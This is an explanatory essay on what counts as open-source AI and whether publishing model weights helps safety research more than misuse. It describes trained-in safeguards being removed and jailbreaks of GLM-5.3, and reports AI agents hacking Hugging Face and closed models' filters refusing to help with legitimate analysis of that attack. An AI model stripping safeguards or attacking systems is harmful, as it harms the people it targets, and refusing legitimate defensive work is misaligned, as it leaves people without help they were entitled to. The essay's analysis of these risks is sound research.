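Stable Diffusion came out under the OpenRAIL-M licence (Open Responsible AI License, with M for "model"). It doesn't limit the size of a user's business, and it lets people sell, alter and share the model, but they must accept a list of forbidden uses and pass it on with every copy. The licence therefore satisfies point 5 but fails both point 6 and the AI definition's requirement that people be free to use a system for any purpose. The volunteers who tested drafts of the AI definition treated similar models the same way. BLOOM, a language model built by an international group of researchers, and StarCoder2, which writes code, would probably have passed with different legal terms.

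A clause that bans harassment is easier to support than one that bars Snapchat from using the model, and it seems harsh to reject both on the same grounds. The OSI leaves responsible use to governments. This sacrifices less protection than it may seem, because licences mostly restrain people who already follow the rules, as Meta's did after LLaMA leaked. A ban on harassment might still deter a company with a reputation to lose.

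The French company Mistral released the weights of its models Mistral 7B and Mixtral under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that, unlike Llama 2's, doesn't restrict users or purposes. It did not release the data or the training code. Without these, the models don't meet the AI definition, and the volunteers failed Mixtral. Whether they meet the older definition depends on whether weights can count as source. A LessWrong commenter in *Open source AI isn't open source* suggested calling such models open source "with hidden supply chain", and thought the restrictions on Llama were a much better reason to deny it the name.

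It is not obvious which kind of release is more open. Mark Dingemanse, a language scientist who helps run an index of openness in AI, argued in juliaferraioli's thread that Mistral should not get a "free 'openness' pass" for publishing the least intelligible part of its system. BLOOM's makers had shared nearly everything and restricted only the use of the weights, and he would have liked to count that as more open. Maffulli considered open source a yes-or-no matter and said that companies that fall short have always tried to blur the line. A regulator deciding who gets an exemption needs a yes-or-no answer, but a researcher choosing a model to study will learn more from an index like Dingemanse's.

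OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, comes closest to satisfying everyone. The institute published the weights, the code and the training data, a collection called Dolma, and OLMo passed the volunteers' test. Dolma's first licence restricted how people could use it, and one critic in the thread would have failed OLMo for that. The institute had by then switched to an open data licence, and juliaferraioli accepted that OLMo now qualified. Someone else pointed out that the institute had not checked the rights to everything in Dolma. A developer that puts an open licence on a collection of web pages cannot give away rights that belong to the people who wrote them.

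Meta has since changed its terms twice. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, a proprietary model and the first of a new family, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). On August 10 it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a home computer. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026) gives the licence as Apache 2.0. The argument against Llama 2 therefore does not apply to Glimmer, which anyone may use for any purpose, including training a rival model. Glimmer may still not meet the AI definition, because an Apache licence on the weights does not oblige Meta to publish its training code or describe its data. Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

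Journalists still use "open source" loosely. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) described Glimmer as open source, while Meta's developer page called it "open-weight".

### Purists and pragmatists on r/LocalLLaMA

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied how people who run AI models at home use the word "open". They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, written between March 2023 and January 2025, and sorted the posts into topics by computer. They then closely read 134 of the most-discussed posts on relevant topics, along with 2,270 comments. Only 55 of those posts were about openness or the reasons for adopting open models, and the rest were about how members build things together.

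The "purists" in the debate were of two quite different sorts. Some wanted the weights, code and data to be open so that others could rebuild the model. One of them, a researcher, complained that "not a single paper since transformers" (the design behind most language models) could be replicated. Others started from traditional software licences, which do not require a game's artwork, for example, to be open along with its code. They saw weights as similar to artwork, which users can supply for themselves, so they thought open code for running a model was enough. By that definition, a developer could keep its weights secret and still call the system open source, which is nearly the opposite of Schneier's position.

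The "pragmatists" cared more about what they could do with a model. One called a language model's source "economically useless" because hardly anyone could afford to retrain the model, and valued the weights much more. They noted that most people and businesses would never come close to Meta's commercial limits. One asked whether everyone could "be at least a bit more grateful" for what Meta had given away.

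The study does not show how many members were in each camp. A single researcher did the coding, and choosing the posts with the most comments probably favours contentious topics. The study is also only indirect evidence about r/MachineLearning. People joined r/LocalLLaMA because they wanted to run downloadable models, and the forum is named after Meta's, so its members would probably be grateful for weights. Researchers who have to reproduce one another's results may care more about data, as the frustrated purist did.

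In threads from before Llama 2, members of r/MachineLearning did not object when Sberbank's image generator was called open source, but they argued over whether the label fit Stable Diffusion's graphical interface.

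## Whether openness helps safety research more than it helps misuse

People who agree on what "open source" means can still disagree about whether to publish a powerful model's weights. Supporters argue that outsiders need the weights to inspect a model's internals, test it rigorously and reproduce results, and that more of this work makes AI safer. They also argue that closed models concentrate power in the few companies that own them. Opponents argue that users can remove a published model's safeguards, that nobody can monitor those users or revoke their access, and that a capable model gives real help to attackers.

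Researchers can test most of these premises, such as whether a safeguard survives tampering or whether a model helps someone break into a network. Nobody seriously disputes that a developer loses control of a published model, as Meta did with LLaMA. People still disagree about how much outside research improves safety, and how much a release adds to what attackers could already do. But measurements can't settle how much extra crime is worth accepting to stop a few companies from becoming too powerful.

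### What researchers do with weights

Researchers cannot study a model's internals through a chat window. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call weights essential for several kinds of work on safety, security and interpretability, which means finding out how a model arrives at its answers. They add that companies regularly retire closed models, so experiments that used them can't be repeated, and that filters meant to protect the public can block legitimate research, such as a simulation of human behavior that has to include toxic remarks. The release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best available, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

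Publishing a model's weights makes scrutiny possible but doesn't guarantee it, as Kapoor and colleagues concede. To make AI safer, someone also has to do the research, and the findings have to reach the models people use. Researchers also don't need the weights to be public if they can work on the developer's own machines, as the senators suggested to Meta, although the developer would then choose who examines its models.

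Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* that openness would help even with far more capable systems, because more people could work on technical alignment, roughly the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. They also call the current debate about such systems highly speculative, and their own forecast is speculative too.

### Marginal risk, worked through on phishing

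A model can help a criminal without making crime worse if the criminal already had an equally good tool. Kapoor and colleagues therefore measure an open model's marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what closed models and older tools such as web search already make possible. They propose six steps for assessing this risk. One of their examples is phishing, which Jeffrey Ladish expected to surge after the LLaMA leak.

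The analyst first names the threat and the people behind it, since a lone fraudster and a government's hackers have different resources. The second step is to describe the existing risk (fraudsters already write phishing emails without open models), and the third is to describe the existing defences, chiefly the filters in email services and operating systems. The fourth step, which makes sense only after the first three, is to look for evidence that open models add to the risk. A filter that catches phishing emails regardless of who wrote them will also catch many machine-written ones. The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could deal with whatever risk remains. The last is to state the assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how cheap they will be to run.

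The harm an open model adds depends on what attackers could do without it. As an invented example, suppose a fraudster sends 10,000 emails, filters let 2% through, and 5% of the people who receive one fall for it, which makes ten victims. An open model that doubles the share who fall for it adds ten more. But it adds none if the fraudster could have got equally good emails from a closed chatbot. And if defenders respond with a filter that lets only 1% through, the total returns to ten.

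Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Hazell's 2023 study of phishing, for example, did not cover existing defences or give evidence of marginal risk. The incomplete studies aren't necessarily wrong, but on their own they do not show that open models add to the danger. In their own preliminary analyses, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images of real people. The counts of deepfake models on Civitai support the judgement about images.

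A low marginal risk today is weak evidence about the risk of next year's models. A developer can also make each release look harmless by comparing it only with the one before. If ten releases in a row each add 5% to the harm, no single one looks alarming, but together they add 63%. Kapoor and colleagues stated that their judgement on software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

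### The 2023 warning and its reception on Reddit

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that open-sourcing had brought substantial net benefits for most software and most AI. But they expected some highly capable models, likely to arrive soon, to pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They argued that developers should not open-source such models, at least at first, and looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness.

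Seger and colleagues' argument conflicts less with Kapoor and colleagues' paper than it seems to. Kapoor and colleagues asked what the evidence showed about models that people already had, while Seger and colleagues asked what to do before there is evidence, when nobody can undo a release that turns out badly. Waiting for proof of harm is reasonable for a closed service that its owner can switch off, but much riskier for a model file that people will keep.

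In November 2023 someone posted the abstract of the Seger paper on r/LocalLLaMA. A copy of the thread has two comments. One commenter objected that "security through obscurity (of model weights) does not work", and thought models would have to be orders of magnitude more powerful to carry out the threats in the paper. The commenter also argued that criminals could use stolen access to GPT-4, which was better than anything they could run themselves, and that the people most capable of making biological weapons already had the information. The other commenter replied that "they have already rolled-out such weapons", without saying who "they" were. Two comments on a forum of enthusiasts don't show what people on r/MachineLearning thought.

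The slogan about obscurity does not quite fit, because it warns against relying on a secret design, whereas a developer that withholds weights is withholding the tool itself. The remark about stolen access was much better, but it held only while open models were far behind, and it left out monitoring. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, an essay about an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, argues that attackers who used the best closed models risked exposing their methods and targets to defenders. That risk seems to have deterred some of them, and GLM-5.2 removed it. If this is right, an open model can add to the danger even when it is slightly worse than a closed one. The essay has little evidence about what deterred attackers, though, since those who were deterred left nothing to count.

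### Whether a published model can keep its safeguards

Casper and colleagues' paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2026, is a review of the field. Its 22 authors include Seger as well as Bommasani, who helped lead the more sceptical 2024 paper. The review lists 16 unsolved technical problems, from choosing training data to tracking what happens to a model after its release.

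Users can disable a filter that runs alongside a downloaded model as easily as they disabled Stable Diffusion's. Safeguards trained into the model are harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues warn that enough further training can undo them in any model, so developers can only hope to make removal laborious. People have already produced thousands of open-weight text models with the safeguards trained out.

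Developers might do better to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from texts on risky biology. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents for the final stage and kept those that looked harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

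The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on harmless biology that serves as a proxy for knowledge of weapons. The filtered models did badly on these questions but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They were also substantially resistant to learning the missing material, through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or fragments of text. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

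This is the best evidence that a published model can keep a safeguard, but it has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood such prompts combined with further training. The models were small, and the researchers had not tried to make them competitive with the best of their size. Casper and colleagues note that other researchers found filtering ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. It is also unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and a model that has never read about software flaws can't help to fix them.

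### Four to seven months behind

The marginal risk of an open model also depends on how far it trails the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

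The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, some suitable for a beginner and others requiring ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. The higher figure comes mainly from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such simulations, and they have no active defenders. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

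Models released a few months apart can still differ greatly in ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had recorded, and GLM-5.2 only matched models from before those jumps. The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also rated GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models and similar to Opus 4.6. The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

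AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix flaws before attackers get anything comparable without safeguards. This helps only if defenders fix the flaws in time, and the gap has been getting shorter.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai made its next model, GLM-5.3, by training GLM-5.2 further. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws. In August 2026, only selected security partners had access, in controlled environments. OpenAI had also tried staged access with GPT-2, but Z.ai was responding to a more specific danger. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws,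 ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic published a critical report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on September 29, after the model came out. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking capabilities available to malicious people, though they accepted that it could also help defenders.

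The range of 64% to 100% measures how often the safeguards failed, not how often a real attack would succeed. It also matters less than it appears to, because stronger refusals would have lasted only until people trained them away. GLM-5.3's hacking ability matters more, and others' tests of it broadly support Anthropic. CAISI had already ranked the model first among open-weight models for cyber capability. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

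Evidence from outside the laboratory is patchier. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attack shows that the threat is real, but a single case doesn't establish whether the attackers would have done as well with other tools.

Open weights can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used the open-weights model GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack because commercial models refused, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Questions about the break-in had triggered the closed models' security filters. The episode is evidence against the idea that closed models are safe by default, since a closed company's agents carried out the attack and closed companies' filters hindered the response.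 But defenders can also be given access to a model without its weights being published. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that the dispute set Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, against Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia and wants the United States to develop more open models. Their positions are closer than this suggests. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reported that Anthropic had insisted in July that it never wanted open models banned. Amodei has also called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

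Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that people can strip out safeguards and that developers can't recall a model, but still opposes a ban on open-weight models. Most of the capable ones are Chinese, so an American ban would leave the world using those. He wants the American government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. He is right that one country's ban would not remove the existing models. But his plan depends on safeguards that users can't easily remove, and nobody yet has safeguards like that against hacking.

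### Concentration of power

Some supporters of open models care less about research than about who will control AI. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) opposed proposals to license the development of powerful models. He argued that a general-purpose model can always be used for harm, so regulators could prevent misuse only by denying everyone direct access to the full model. The public would get a restricted service, while the companies behind it kept a far more powerful model. Others would then try to steal the weights or train their own, so the technology would end up with the very rich and the unscrupulous. He thought it safer to give everyone access to the full models, because most people would use them to create and protect.

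Having more well-meaning people helps only where they can act in time. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one flaw in a piece of software, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Howard's worry about power does not depend on well-meaning people acting in time, and it has unexpected support from Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute. According to *Media Monitor*, she calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. This is compatible with her 2023 paper, which opposed publishing some models but did not oppose publishing all of them.

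Publishing a model's weights lets people use that model but doesn't give them the means to make the next one. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 family would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices, and they doubted that open models would reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply the chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. People who rely on open models still depend on a company to release the next one for free, as Llama 2's users depended on Meta.

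### Arguing from interest

Each side accuses the other of presenting its interests as principles. Axios pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture in July, before the GLM-5.3 report. He meant that rules written in the name of safety could protect the largest companies from competitors.

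Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind, sees self-interest on all sides. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, written that same month, he argues that OpenAI and Anthropic oppose open models because these threaten their valuations. But Nvidia gains when many customers train models and none is strong enough to design its own chips, and Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. Academics, he writes, support openness because their research, including his own, depends on it. One could add Z.ai to his list, since Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, wrote that Chinese laboratories had taken every chance for "easy marketing wins" from their openness. The Information reported that Reflection AI, an American developer of open models with heavy backing from Nvidia, has lobbied for lighter rules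 on them.

Artzi still thinks the safety concerns are valid, and that there are good arguments for openness, such as privacy and a variety of models. He wants more attention to harder questions, such as who will pay to train open models and how much Chinese industrial policy is behind them.

Anthropic, Nvidia and most academics who favour open weights have interests in the debate, which is a good reason to check their claims but doesn't show that the claims are false. AISI and CAISI do not sell models, though governments have interests too, and their results agree with Anthropic's main point that open models are becoming good at hacking and have weak safeguards. Anyone with the hardware can also download GLM-5.3 and repeat Anthropic's tests on it. Outsiders will find it harder to check the comparison with Claude, because they can test Claude's safeguards only through a service that Anthropic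 controls.
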